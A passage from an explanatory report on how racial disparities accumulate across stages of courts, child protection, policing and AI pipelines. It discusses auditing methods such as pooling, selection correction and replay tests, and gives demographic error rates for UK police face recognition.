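Sometimes the disparity at each stage is too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers can then use meta-analysis, a technique for combining the results of separate studies, by treating each stage as a study. They usually average the estimated effects of race across all stages, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

Suppose eight stages each show 10.5% higher odds of a severe decision for one group, an effect of 0.10 on the log scale, and each estimate has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.08. An effect must normally be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so none of the eight qualifies. But if the estimates are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.08 divided by the square root of eight, or 0.028. The average is then about three and a half times its standard error,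 so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In *Race and Cumulative Discrimination in the Prosecution of Criminal Defendants*, Stolzenberg, D'Alessio and Eitle (2013) pooled eight decision points this way, using records from large US counties between 1990 and 2004. Race had a statistically significant effect at only two of the eight, but the pooled estimate was that Black defendants had about 42% higher odds of a severe sanction, after controlling for prior record and other factors. According to *Cumulative Disadvantage*, the same analysis found no significant overall effect for Hispanic defendants.

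A pooled estimate like the 42% is an average across stages, so it doesn't show how much disadvantage has grown by the end of the process. In the camera example, where three stages each had a ratio of 1.10, the average ratio is 1.10 but the end-to-end ratio is 1.33. Pooling can still show that a pattern of small disparities is real.

Sutton's 26% is also not directly comparable with the 42%, because it is a difference in chances, not odds. His 14.9% and 18.7% correspond to a difference in odds of about 31%.

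The same defendants appear at several stages, so the pooled estimates are not fully independent, and a researcher who ignores this will make the average look more certain than it is. Pooling also lets opposite effects cancel. Including Manhattan's dismissals in the same average as its detentions and plea offers would pull the result toward zero.

Sutton's study and the pooled study by Stolzenberg and colleagues used the same federal series of court data but reached conflicting results. Sutton found a strong racial disparity in detention, while the pooled study found significant effects only at sentencing. The studies covered different years, used different statistical models and differed in whether they included women, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflict. So several studies support the claim that detention is the main source of the gap, but one does not.

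### Evidence against steady growth

A study of pathways through juvenile court found much less accumulation than the adult studies might suggest. Zane, Welsh and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways Through Juvenile Justice*, examined 95,670 referrals to juvenile courts in 140 counties across four states. They ranked 14 possible pathways from least to most punitive and estimated the chance of each with multinomial logistic regression, which models all the pathways together and so avoids the problem with Manhattan's percentages. They then compared racial and ethnic groups using both ratios and percentage-point differences.

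The gaps were largest for the most punitive pathways, but neither the ratios nor the percentage-point gaps grew steadily from the mildest pathway to the harshest, as they should have if disadvantage accumulated steadily. Minority youths were also more likely than white youths to follow some of the least punitive pathways. Zane and colleagues concluded that support for cumulative disadvantage was limited. However, they found large differences at detention and urged researchers to pay more attention to such early outcomes.

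This result deserves as much weight as the studies that found accumulation, because it covers far more places than the Manhattan study and far more cases than Sutton's. A weak result is also harder to dismiss in juvenile courts than in courts bound by strict rules. Bias might be expected to show most clearly in juvenile courts because their procedures are less formal, and Sutton cites the view that informality leaves more room for influences outside the law.

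The findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies tested different things. Sutton tested whether minority defendants were more likely to reach one particular end point. Zane and colleagues tested whether the gap grew at every step up a ranking, which is a stronger claim. The first can be true when the second is false, as in the Manhattan felony figures. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to receive the harshest combination of outcomes, just as likely to receive the next harshest, and less likely to receive the two below that. They were also more likely to be detained and then have their case dismissed (15% to 12%), a ratio about as high as the one for the harshest combination.

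Ranking outcomes by severity also requires judgment. The Manhattan researchers ranked "detained, dismissed" as less severe than "released, not dismissed, not incarcerated," but someone who lost a job after three weeks in jail might prefer a fine. Swapping those two rows would change the pattern of gaps along the ranking.

In England and Wales, the ethnic gap in imprisonment is well documented, but how it builds up is less clear. Lymperopoulou (2025), in *Cumulative disadvantage and ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system*, reports that ethnic minority people are 27% of prisoners and 18% of the population, which makes them about 1.7 times as likely as other people to be in prison. The ratio doesn't show where the gap arose or how much of it reflects differences in age or offending. Government reviews have documented inequalities at separate stages, but working out how they combine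 requires linked records that follow each person from one agency to the next.

Together, these studies suggest that small or moderate disparities at several stages can leave minority defendants noticeably worse off at the end, and that detention often contributes a lot. They don't support the idea that every stage widens the gap, or that the gap grows by a predictable amount each time.

### What each method needs from an AI pipeline's logs

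Any method that follows cases from start to finish needs a case number that stays the same across every system and a record of each decision, including decisions to end a case. Courts keep these records because the law requires them to account for defendants. A software pipeline may keep records only of the cases it passes on. If the street camera saves footage of the people it flags and deletes the rest, nobody can later calculate what share of each group it flagged.

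For chained probabilities, the log also has to show which route each case took. For example, the matching system might send confident matches straight to the third system and doubtful ones to a human reviewer, and each route would have its own rates. The log also needs the version of each model. If the vendor replaces the matching model in March, multiplying January's flag rates by April's match rates gives a result that doesn't apply to the pipeline in either month.

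A court file normally concerns one defendant throughout, but a false face match moves the case from the person filmed to someone else, who may belong to a different group. The log therefore has to record both people's groups, and the analyst has to decide whose treatment to compare at each step. For the flag, that is the person filmed, and for the police visit, it is the person visited.

Estimating combinations of decisions adds little where each "no" ends the case. Three systems in a row then have only four possible outcomes, which the rates at each stage already describe. The method is more useful where cases continue after an adverse decision. A benefits office might flag a claim for fraud, demand more documents, delay payment and still pay in the end. Its log would have to record how long each step lasted and how it affected the claimant, because a final entry of "paid" would not show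 this. The office would also need many cases, because five yes-or-no decisions can produce 32 combinations, and some will have very few cases. Even with 159,206 misdemeanor cases, the Manhattan researchers left the rarest combinations out of their main results. The office should also decide how to rank the combinations before anyone sees the results, or it could choose whichever order makes the gap look smallest.

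Path analysis of an AI pipeline requires a log of the information passed between stages as well as the decisions. In the courts, both detained and released defendants reach sentencing, so researchers can compare them. Only flagged people reach the face-matching system, so an analyst would need something that still varies among them, such as the suspicion score or the wording of a summary. The log would also need to include facts about each case that were fixed before the first system handled it, for the same reason that Sutton used the arrest charge. Engineers who can rerun the later system with altered scores can measure the effect of those scores without path analysis.

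Pooling needs the least data: each stage's estimated disparity, its standard error, and whether being passed on helps or harms the person. A company that buys its three systems from three vendors could pool their estimates even if no vendor would release individual cases. But without case numbers shared across the systems, it couldn't tell how much the estimates draw on the same cases, so it couldn't say how certain the average is.

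## Tracing an outcome gap to the stages that produced it

Testing each stage separately for the source of a gap, by comparing people who arrived there with the same record, misses any bias in the earlier officials' decisions that are part of that record. Sentencing studies that control for detention, for example, miss bias in the detention decision. If earlier officials applied different standards to different groups in deciding whose case went forward, the people who reach the judge may also differ between groups in ways the record doesn't show.

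### Controlling away the inherited disparity

The legal scholar Ian Ayres uses the term included variable bias for the error of controlling for a variable that itself reflects discrimination. Suppose prosecutors bring the serious version of a charge against 60% of one group's defendants and 40% of another's, for the same conduct. Every judge gives three years for the serious version and one year for the lesser one. The average sentences are then 2.2 years and 1.8 years, a difference of almost five months. Once a researcher controls for the charge, the difference is zero. That is correct for the judges, who gave the same sentence for the same charge, but it leaves out the extra months that one group serves because of the prosecutors' charging decisions.

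Ayres illustrated the problem with loan data in a talk covered by Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*. Dropping the controls he considered suspect raised the estimated effect of being Hispanic by more than 400%. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) rose from 1.54 to 7.62, so a disparity that chance could have explained became clearly significant. He suggested capping the effect of plausibly legitimate controls instead of dropping them.

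The distortion can be large in policing too. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung et al., 2018) found that the usual tests can substantially understate disparities in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. An earlier version, *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact*, sets out a remedy called risk-adjusted regression. The researcher uses all available facts to estimate how useful a decision would be, such as the chance that a search finds a weapon, and then compares groups at equal estimated risk. A fact about a person can then explain a disparity only as far as it predicts the risk. The method works only where the decision has a clear and measurable purpose.

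Leaving out all earlier decisions can also mislead. Charges partly reflect what people did, so a researcher who ignores them may mistake a difference in conduct for discrimination (omitted variable bias). Whether to control for the charge depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the judges' own contribution or the whole gap since arrest. The two can differ greatly. In the path analysis of felony cases in a northern US city, the total effect of race on imprisonment was more than three times the direct effect. Omori, Early and Torres draw on 86,340 cases from Miami-Dade County in *A theoretical and empirical critique of racial innocence in sentencing*. They object that sentencing research often starts from convicted defendants and so disregards inequality in charging and plea bargaining.

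### Survivors of a biased stage

Even a test of the later stage alone can give the wrong answer, because a biased early stage changes who is left to compare. In a hypothetical example, an employer has 100 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and the first stage holds group B to a higher standard.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 strong, 40 average, 20 weak | 40 strong, 40 average, 20 weak |
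| Pass the first stage | 40 strong, 40 average | 40 strong |
| Pass the second stage | 30 strong, 10 average | 20 strong |
| Second-stage pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Second-stage pass rate, strong applicants only | 75% | 50% |

An auditor who checks the second stage finds that it passes 50% of each group. But it passes three-quarters of group A's strong applicants and only half of group B's. If it had applied the same standard to both groups, it would have passed 30 of group B's 40 remaining applicants, or 75%, and the auditor might have reported bias against group A.

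The pattern reverses in a burden pipeline. If police bring weaker cases against one group, as they may have done in Manhattan, a fair prosecutor drops a larger share of that group's cases, and equal dismissal rates would be a sign of bias.

*Racial Sentencing Disparities and Differential Progression Through the Criminal Justice System* (McConnell, 2022) measures how much looking only at cases that reach sentencing distorts estimates of sentencing gaps. It links arrest records to sentences in the US federal courts, in New Orleans and in the country's 75 most populous counties. The distortion arises only if groups differ in how likely they are to reach sentencing, and if the unrecorded facts that move a case forward, such as a particularly vulnerable victim, also affect the sentence.

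His statistical model estimates how far each arrestee's case proceeds and what sentence follows. It also estimates the correlation between the unrecorded factors that affect these two outcomes. To separate the outcomes, he needed something that affects whether a case goes forward but not the sentence. In New Orleans, he used the leniency of the prosecutor who first screened the case, because the office assigned those prosecutors at random.

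| Comparison | Longer sentences than white defendants, ignoring selection | After correcting for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts, Black defendants | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| New Orleans, Black defendants | 25.3% | 29.7% |
| Large counties, prison sentences, Black defendants | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Large counties, prison sentences, Hispanic defendants | 13.8% | 15.9% |

In New Orleans, 34% of Black arrestees reached sentencing, compared with 26% of white arrestees. The white defendants who were sentenced therefore tended to have more serious cases in ways the data didn't capture, which made the racial gap in sentences look 15% smaller than it was. For Hispanic defendants in the large counties, the gap looked 13% smaller than it was. In the federal courts, Black and white arrestees reached sentencing at almost the same rate, and correcting for this difference in case seriousness changed nothing.

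McConnell concludes that federal judges are largely responsible for the federal gap, but this goes further than his test can support. Correcting for selection accounts for people who disappear from the data, but not for what earlier officials did to the people who remain. For example, a prosecutor can lengthen a sentence by adding a heavier charge, without removing anyone from the data. McConnell did treat sentencing under a mandatory minimum as a separate stage and again found no selection bias, but mandatory minimum charges could still have affected the gap.

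He also warns against the common shortcut of giving everyone who dropped out the lowest outcome in the data. In one of his simulations, the true gap was 0.10. Ignoring selection gave an estimate of 0.05, and the shortcut gave 0.37. His own model recovered 0.10, though he had generated the data to fit its assumptions. An analyst who enters a risk score of zero for everyone an earlier AI stage removed would be taking the same shortcut.

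### Random assignment in child protection

The most complete attempt to trace a gap through a real system is a study of Michigan's child protective services. When someone calls the state hotline to report abuse or neglect, a screener spends about 15 minutes on the call and decides whether to open an investigation. Screeners open one for about 60% of calls. An investigator then visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care, which happens in about 3.5% of investigations. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 206,570 calls and 244,576 investigations. To compare Black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment at home, it uses a new investigation within six months as the measure of maltreatment.

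Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who went into foster care. Baron and colleagues got around this problem by using the way the agency assigns work. The hotline routes each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices give most cases to investigators in rotation. The researchers left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports, which offices assign differently. For the rest, chance largely determines who handles which child, so each screener's calls involve a similar mix of children.

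If a screener's calls almost never end in foster care, nearly all the children stay at home, and their later maltreatment rate is close to what the rate for all reported children would be if they all stayed at home. Many screeners have placement rates near zero, but none has a rate of exactly zero, so the researchers plotted maltreatment rates against placement rates and extended the line to a placement rate of zero. They estimated that 12.9% of Black children and 14.1% of white children in the calls were at risk of further maltreatment.

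With this figure they could calculate how often screeners acted on the children who were at risk:

share of at-risk children investigated = 1 − (share of all children turned away and later maltreated) ÷ (share of all children at risk)

Suppose 130 of 1,000 children are at risk, and screeners turn away 52 who later suffer maltreatment. The screeners miss 52 of the 130, or 40%, so they open investigations for the other 60%. A similar formula gives the investigation rate for children who were not at risk. For the second stage, the researchers repeated the procedure using investigators who rarely recommended foster care.

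| Decision | Unwarranted disparity, Black minus white | Relative to the average rate | Gap with ordinary controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener opens an investigation | 5.0 points | 8% | 3.7 points |
| Investigator chooses foster care | 1.7 points | 50% | 1.0 point |
| Foster care, counted from the call | 1.1 points | 55% | |

Measured from the call, Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for maltreatment. The 55% is the gap divided by the average placement rate of 2%. The end-to-end ratio uses the white rate as its denominator, so it would be somewhat above 1.55. At both stages, ordinary controls for facts such as age and type of allegation gave a smaller gap than the researchers' method.

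Baron and colleagues attribute between 13% and 19% of the total gap to screeners and the rest to investigators. They give two figures because the answer depends on the order of the calculation. The figures for at-risk children show why:

| At-risk children | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated after a call | 59.5% | 63.3% | 1.06 |
| Placed in foster care once investigated | 7.6% | 13.4% | 1.76 |
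| Placed in foster care, counted from the call | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.88 |

Screeners opened investigations for an extra 3.8% of Black at-risk children. If investigators had placed those extra children at the white rate of 7.6%, screening would have added 0.3 points to the final gap. At the Black rate of 13.4%, it added 0.5 points. The 0.2-point difference exists only because both stages are biased in the same direction, and no calculation can determine which stage it belongs to. Adding the logs of the stage ratios gives the same split whichever stage is counted first, and attributes about a tenth of the gap among at-risk children to screening.

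The method is better supported in Michigan than it would be in many systems, because foster care is rare there. The investigators' disparity stays between 1.2 and 2.1 points whether the researchers assume that all of the placed children would have suffered maltreatment at home or that none would have. If investigators placed half of all children, that range would be too wide to tell us much. The method also requires that screeners and investigators affect later maltreatment only through the decision to place a child. An investigator's visit might change how parents behave, but the researchers found that this effect would have to be large, and opposite for Black and white families, to make the disparity vanish.

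Because the analysis starts at the phone call, it leaves out any bias in whom teachers, doctors and neighbors report. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), by four of the same researchers, used national data instead of one state's and made weaker assumptions. It also found that Black children enter foster care at higher rates than white children with the same potential for maltreatment.

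### Which children the gap harms

Among children at risk of further maltreatment, Michigan placed Black children in foster care at a rate four percentage points higher than white children. Among children without that risk, the gap was about half a percentage point and too small to distinguish from chance. This difference complicates what most people would conclude from the results, that Michigan takes too many Black children from their parents. If foster care protects children in danger, the gap may instead harm white children whom investigators left in dangerous homes.

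Baron and colleagues lean toward this interpretation. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved schooling and reduced later maltreatment and adult criminal convictions for both Black and white children. Baron and colleagues calculate that lowering the placement rate of Black children to the white rate would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%.

The evidence of benefits comes from studies of children whose placement depended on which investigator they happened to get, but foster care may work differently elsewhere. The calculation also leaves out what parents lose. A child counts as at risk if a new investigation would follow within six months, which requires someone to report the family again and a screener to act on the report. If people report Black families more readily, some of the Black children in the high-risk group were in no more danger than white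 children in the low-risk group, and foster care didn't protect them from anything. The researchers accept that over-reporting is possible, and point out that it would make the true disparity larger than their estimate.

So the same final decision can burden one child and benefit another, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. The investigators' contribution to the gap is clearer. Among at-risk children, white investigators' placement rate was 8.4 points higher for Black children than for white children, while Black investigators' rate was 5.7 points higher for white children. This fits with investigators giving families of their own race the benefit of the doubt, and most investigators in Michigan are white.

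### When the public is the first stage

Police records usually begin even later than child protection records, after a member of the public has decided to call. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2024) treats that call as a stage. For people alike in conduct and circumstances, the chance of police action is the chance that someone reports them multiplied by the chance that police then stop them and act on the report. Bias can enter through either factor, but the data normally cover only reported incidents, and there is no reliable record of who had committed a crime.

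Suppose police act against 50% of the offenders and 10% of the innocent people callers report, regardless of race. Callers are quicker to report Black people than white people, so only 30% of the Black people they report are offenders, compared with 60% of the white people. Police then act against 34% of the reported white people and 22% of the reported Black people. The police have treated both groups identically and callers have treated Black people worse, yet the police records appear to show bias against white people.

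Han and colleagues think something like this happened in New Orleans. They compared how often 911 emergency calls led to stops and police action in New Orleans and New York. Most New York precincts with a statistically significant gap showed harsher treatment of Black and Hispanic people, while most of those in New Orleans showed harsher treatment of white people. The researchers attribute the New Orleans result to callers over-reporting incidents that involved minorities.

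That explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The same figures would result if callers were even-handed and the police were harsher toward white people. The framework can identify the source of a bias only if the researcher assumes that the other possible sources are unbiased. It also assumes that race and crime are unrelated among people in the same circumstances. The researchers had to use the police precinct as their measure of circumstances. Calls led to 39% of stops in New Orleans, so over-reporting could affect only part of the policing there.

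The framework also covers "AI-empowered policing", where Han and colleagues assume that nearly everyone the software reports is an offender. Any gap in later police action would then reflect how police treat offenders of different races. That assumption may not hold for a street camera that scans mostly innocent people. If the camera wrongly flags more innocent members of one group, it creates the same problem as the careless callers.

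Han and colleagues also show why police data can't isolate one stage. To describe the effect of race at the later stage alone, they split race into two variables, one that affects whether police encounter a person and another that affects what police do next. An ideal experiment would change the second but not the first. Since a real person has the same race at both points, earlier researchers could only calculate a range for this effect.

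### Replaying one stage

An engineer can run that experiment on an AI pipeline. To test the third system in the camera pipeline, the engineer takes a case from the log and changes only the name that the system receives, leaving the flag, the match and the footage summary as they were. The engineer then runs the system repeatedly with each version and compares how often it recommends action. Because the versions differ only in the name, the test works even if the cases that reach this stage are stronger for one group than for the other, and it doesn't require knowing who was guilty.

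The result applies only to cases that reached the third system. To learn about people the camera software never flagged, the engineer has to rerun the first stage on footage that includes them.

Where stages interact, the size of a stage's contribution depends on what the other stages receive. Suppose one system scores a file and another recommends whether to act, and the engineer runs all four combinations of names. These figures are invented:

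| Name in the scoring system | Name in the recommending system | Recommends action |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 10% |
| Group B | Group A | 12% |
| Group A | Group B | 13% |
| Group B | Group B | 18% |

The full gap is eight points. Starting from the top row, changing only the name that the scoring system receives adds two points, and changing only the name that the recommending system receives adds three. The remaining three points appear only when both systems receive the group B name. Averaging each system's contribution over the two possible orders of changing the names gives 3.5 points to scoring and 4.5 to recommending. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values.

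For repairs, though, the engineer should start from the bottom row, which is the pipeline as group B experiences it. Making the scoring system ignore the name would remove five of the eight points, and making the recommending system ignore it would remove six. The two reductions add up to more than eight because either repair eliminates the interaction. Five stages would require running 32 combinations, which is feasible for software, although the number of repetitions each combination needs is a separate problem.

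A name is also an imperfect signal of group membership. It can suggest social class, age or religion, so a model that reacts to a name may be reacting to the poverty it associates with the name. Using many names for each group, matched as closely as possible on class, reduces this problem. The rest of the file may also reveal the group through an address, a school or a summary that an earlier model wrote. If the engineer changes only the name, the test measures only part of the effect of group membership, and any contradictions in the file may produce answers that no real case would.

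The main difference between a replay and the Michigan method is that a replay measures how a stage responds to the signal the engineer changed, while the Michigan method measures unwarranted disparity. That disparity also includes harm through other characteristics, such as a rule that penalizes people from poor neighborhoods without predicting anything useful. A stage could therefore give identical answers for every pair of names and still treat equally deserving groups differently.

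Matched-pair tests have a less obvious weakness, which Neumark (2010) discusses in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. Employers may believe that two groups are equally good on average but that one varies more in qualities a résumé doesn't show. If the hiring standard is high and the tester sends mediocre résumés, only someone with exceptional hidden qualities would meet it, so the more varied group gets more interviews. If the résumés are excellent, the other group would have the advantage. A model that has learned such a pattern could behave the same way, so results from a single artificial file may not hold for better or worse ones. Replaying logged cases helps because real cases range from weak to strong.

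Replays don't work on human reviewers, who would remember a case the second time. Instead, a company could use Michigan's method of assigning cases to reviewers in strict rotation. It could then compare lenient and strict reviewers who had received similar cases. Rotation costs little, but the company has to start before anyone needs the data.

### Where to correct the gap

In a benefit pipeline, correcting a late stage helps only the people who passed the earlier ones. Suppose the employer in the hiring example repairs the second stage, so that it passes 75% of strong applicants from both groups. The employer now hires 30 people from group B instead of 20, but it still hires 40 from group A. The missing ten are average applicants from group B whom the first stage turned away. The employer could equalize the totals by hiring all 40 of group B's strong applicants, but then strong applicants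 from group A would face a higher bar than those from group B, and group B's average applicants would still have no chance.

A burden pipeline leaves more room for late repairs because a later official can still release people, but that official needs evidence unaffected by the earlier stage. An official who receives only a name and a score has little reason to doubt a face match, even when the original footage can show that it is wrong.

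Making a late stage milder for everyone also helps the group that earlier stages over-select. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes*, Bushway, Jordan and colleagues (2025) argue that the most important sources of racial disparity in case outcomes are rules that are too punitive in general, which fall hardest on Black people because police arrest them more often. In the camera example, 50 innocent people from one group and 67 from the other faced a police stop. Halving the third system's recommendations would reduce the number of extra people stopped in the second group from about 17 to about 8, but the ratio would stay at 1.33, so an auditor who tracks only ratios would record no improvement.

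Another late repair adjusts the decisions themselves. *Post Hoc Interventions in Criminal Sentencing* examines a proposal by Jönsson and colleagues to estimate how much race or sex influenced a sentence and then correct the sentence by that amount. If the estimate controls for charges and detention, included variable bias carries over into the correction, and the adjusted sentences keep any disparity that came from prosecutors.

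The Michigan researchers calculated what a late repair would require in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024). They trained separate models for Black and white children to predict each investigated child's risk of further maltreatment. The algorithm would recommend foster care when the predicted risk exceeded a threshold. To match the existing placement rates, that threshold had to be 29.9% for white children and 24.2% for Black children. At these thresholds, the gap among at-risk children was about four points, compared with 5.8 for human investigators.

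Lowering the threshold for white children to 28.6% closed the gap among investigated children, but not among all the children in the calls, because screeners had already turned away more of the at-risk white children. Closing that wider gap required lowering the threshold to 28.0%. The algorithm would then place 7.5% of investigated at-risk white children and 7.0% of investigated at-risk Black children, which would offset the difference that screeners had introduced.

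Making the whole system equal therefore makes its last stage unequal. A stage audit of the algorithm would pass the 28.6% threshold and fail the 28.0% one, while an end-to-end audit would do the opposite. Even with equal totals, the at-risk white children whom screeners turned away stay at home. The lower threshold places other white children instead, some of whom would have been safe with their parents. Baron and colleagues don't claim that the policy would make children better off overall.

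Any such correction also depends on accurate records of group membership. The researchers compared the agency's files with school records, in which families state their own race, and found that investigators had misclassified 8 to 9% of Black and white children, mostly as multiracial or "other." Studies of only the children recorded by the agency as Black or white leave these children out. Among at-risk children, this omission hid about 24% of the investigators' unwarranted disparity, or two points out of 8.3, though the standard error of the 8.3-point total was 3.7 points. The misclassified Black children appeared to be at slightly lower risk than the others, which is evidence against the suspicion that investigators relabel risky cases to hide discrimination.

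The mislabeling would also weaken the algorithmic repair. An agency that sets one threshold for children recorded as Black and another for those recorded as white has no corrected threshold for a Black child recorded as "other." In the camera pipeline, the group label might come from software that predicts race from a face. If the software misclassifies members of one group more often, the correction will miss more of them.

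## Face detection, identification and recommendation in policing

UK police run a pipeline similar to the invented camera pipeline in the earlier examples. Forces search about 25,000 face images a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software. The face images typically come from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media. The software finds the face, turns it into a template (a list of numbers that describes it) and scores how similar that template is to each stored one. A trained operator looks through the best-scoring photographs and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer.

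| Stage | Output | Main errors | Who is harmed in a police search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Position of each face | Misses a face | Victims, if the face was the offender's |
| Quality check | Image accepted or rejected | Rejects a usable image, or accepts a poor one | Victims, or people in the database who resemble a blurred face |
| Database search | A similarity score for each stored photograph | Scores the right person too low or a wrong one too high | Victims, or lookalikes in the database |
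| Ranking | A short list of candidates | Lists only wrong people | Everyone on the list |
| Officer's review | Pursue or drop | Accepts a wrong candidate, or drops the right one | The person police arrest, or victims |

### Finding a face and judging the image

Detection now almost never fails on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec's software, which UK police were using for these searches, on images of 401 volunteers. In 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database, the software failed to extract a face only once, from a picture of a Black man. One failure is too few to show a gap between groups. The laboratory's staff had also intervened on 28 images with odd results, for example by marking the eyes by hand where the software hadn't found them. The pictures, with about 200 pixels between the eyes,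 were much sharper than a typical frame of security video.

Group differences in missed matches tend to begin with poor images. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, gives two examples. Dim lighting underexposes dark-skinned faces, while strong lighting can overexpose fair-skinned ones. A camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people captures their faces at an angle. Either problem makes the software more likely to miss a true match.

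Bad images can also produce false matches. *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June 2026 by Patrick Grother of NIST, shows a tiny, low-resolution face getting a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's. A quality check that rejects such images protects people in the database from false matches. But if the lighting is worse for one group, the check also rejects more of that group's images, which makes crimes by its members harder to solve with face recognition.

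Errors at these first two stages can offset later errors. Suppose a live street camera detects 98% of one group's faces and 90% of another's, and the matching software then raises a false alarm on 0.10% of the first group's detected faces and 0.12% of the second's. Among 100,000 innocent passers-by from each group, 98 from the first and 108 from the second would set off a false alarm. The second group's false alarm rate is 1.10 times the first's, compared with 1.20 times for the matching software alone, because the camera misses more of the second group's faces and missed faces can't be matched with anyone. Fixing only the detection gap would raise the overall ratio to 1.20.

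If the same detection software were used in an automated passport gate, and failed to detect 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, members of the second group would be five times as likely to have to queue for a human officer. The missed detections that protected them on the street would deny them service at the gate. Anyone combining ratios from different stages therefore has to choose one harm first, such as an innocent passer-by setting off an alarm, and count every stage's errors by their effect on that harm.

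### Searching the database

Every search system has a threshold, the lowest similarity score at which it returns a candidate. Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates but also some right ones. The National Physical Laboratory searched for its volunteers in a database of about 180,000 police photographs, once with each volunteer's photograph included and once without it. In the table, "found" means the right person came first or second and scored above the threshold. "Wrong person" means the search returned at least one candidate when the volunteer wasn't in the database.

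| Threshold | Found: Asian | Found: White | Found: Black | Wrong person: Asian | Wrong person: White | Wrong person: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 51.0% |

At the strictest setting, the groups differ only in how often the right person is found, and Black offenders are the most likely to go unidentified. At 0.80 that difference nearly disappears, but the groups now differ in how often searches return false candidates. The table groups searches by the person in the search image, but most wrong candidates belong to the same group as that person, so the extra false candidates are mainly Black and Asian people in the database. The averages also hide a large difference between Black women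 and Black men. At 0.80, searches return a wrong person 9.9% of the time for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

At 0.80, the Black rate is about 140 times the white rate, but this ratio is unreliable because the white rate's standard error is as large as the rate itself. One more false match would have changed the ratio a great deal. At 0.70, where there are plenty of errors to count, the ratio is 4.4 and the difference in percentage points is far larger than at 0.80.

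Police have tended to prefer lenient thresholds. The Home Office *Summary* reports an over 99% chance of finding the right person at the setting police use, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's figures. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed for a system with known biases after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The size of the disparity at this stage therefore depended partly on a policy decision.

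Better software can shrink the gap between demographic groups. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. The algorithm made no errors at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Gaps returned outside that range. At a much stricter setting, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers. At a lenient setting that put forward a wrong person in 5% of searches, the rate of false candidates differed significantly only by age.

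A perfect score on 180,000 photographs is weaker evidence than it sounds for a database of 19 million. The test found no errors in roughly 3,900 searches, but the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,300. By the laboratory's rule of thumb, false matches rise roughly in proportion to the size of the database, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one. The test therefore can't rule out that as many as 8% of full-size searches would return a wrong candidate at the same threshold. It also doesn't show how those errors would divide between groups.

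In 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups, and its latest results show that large differences persist in at least some current algorithms. One chart in Grother's 2026 slides shows how often an algorithm wrongly matched photographs of different men aged 20 to 35. It matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, some fifteen times as often. In a chart of database searches, Grother highlights false positive rates of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

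These errors occur even with excellent photographs. NIST suggests that having too few members of a group in the training images may be a cause, and adds that the effect grows when both the database and the search images contain many members of that group. A police force that arrests one group more often will have more photographs of that group on file, which gives the algorithm more chances to mistake one member for another.

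### Ranking the candidates

Many investigative searches use no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, however poor the scores. When the image is good and the right person is in the database, that person nearly always comes first. The Cognitec software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. If the person isn't in the database, someone else comes first, and Grother gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case as 100%.

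The number of lists that contain only innocent people then depends on how often police search for someone whose photograph they don't hold. Suppose that happens in 400 of 1,000 searches. With no threshold, officers would receive 1,000 lists, 400 of which contain only innocent people. With Cognitec's threshold at 0.80, they would receive 594 lists that contain the right person and about 11 that contain only innocent people.

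A match-score threshold reduces wrong matches in every group, but not equally. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would come first in searches for people who were not in the database, if six groups defined by sex and ethnicity each supplied the same number of search images. Without a threshold, every search put a wrong person first, who was a Black woman in 20% of searches and a white man in 13%. With a threshold of 0.70, about two-thirds of searches returned nobody, and these figures fell to about 13% and just over 1%. Black women then made up 37% of the remaining wrong candidates and white men 4%, so the ratio between the two groups rose from 1.5 to about 9.

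The laboratory also adjusted the results to match the mix of people police arrest. With the threshold again at 0.70, white men then made up 69% of the search images and 29% of the wrong candidates at the top of the list. Black women made up 1% of the images and 9% of the wrong candidates. Police choose whose images to search for before any of the software runs, and the laboratory points out that this choice affects who is wrongly suggested, sometimes more than the algorithm's own bias does.

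### Live cameras

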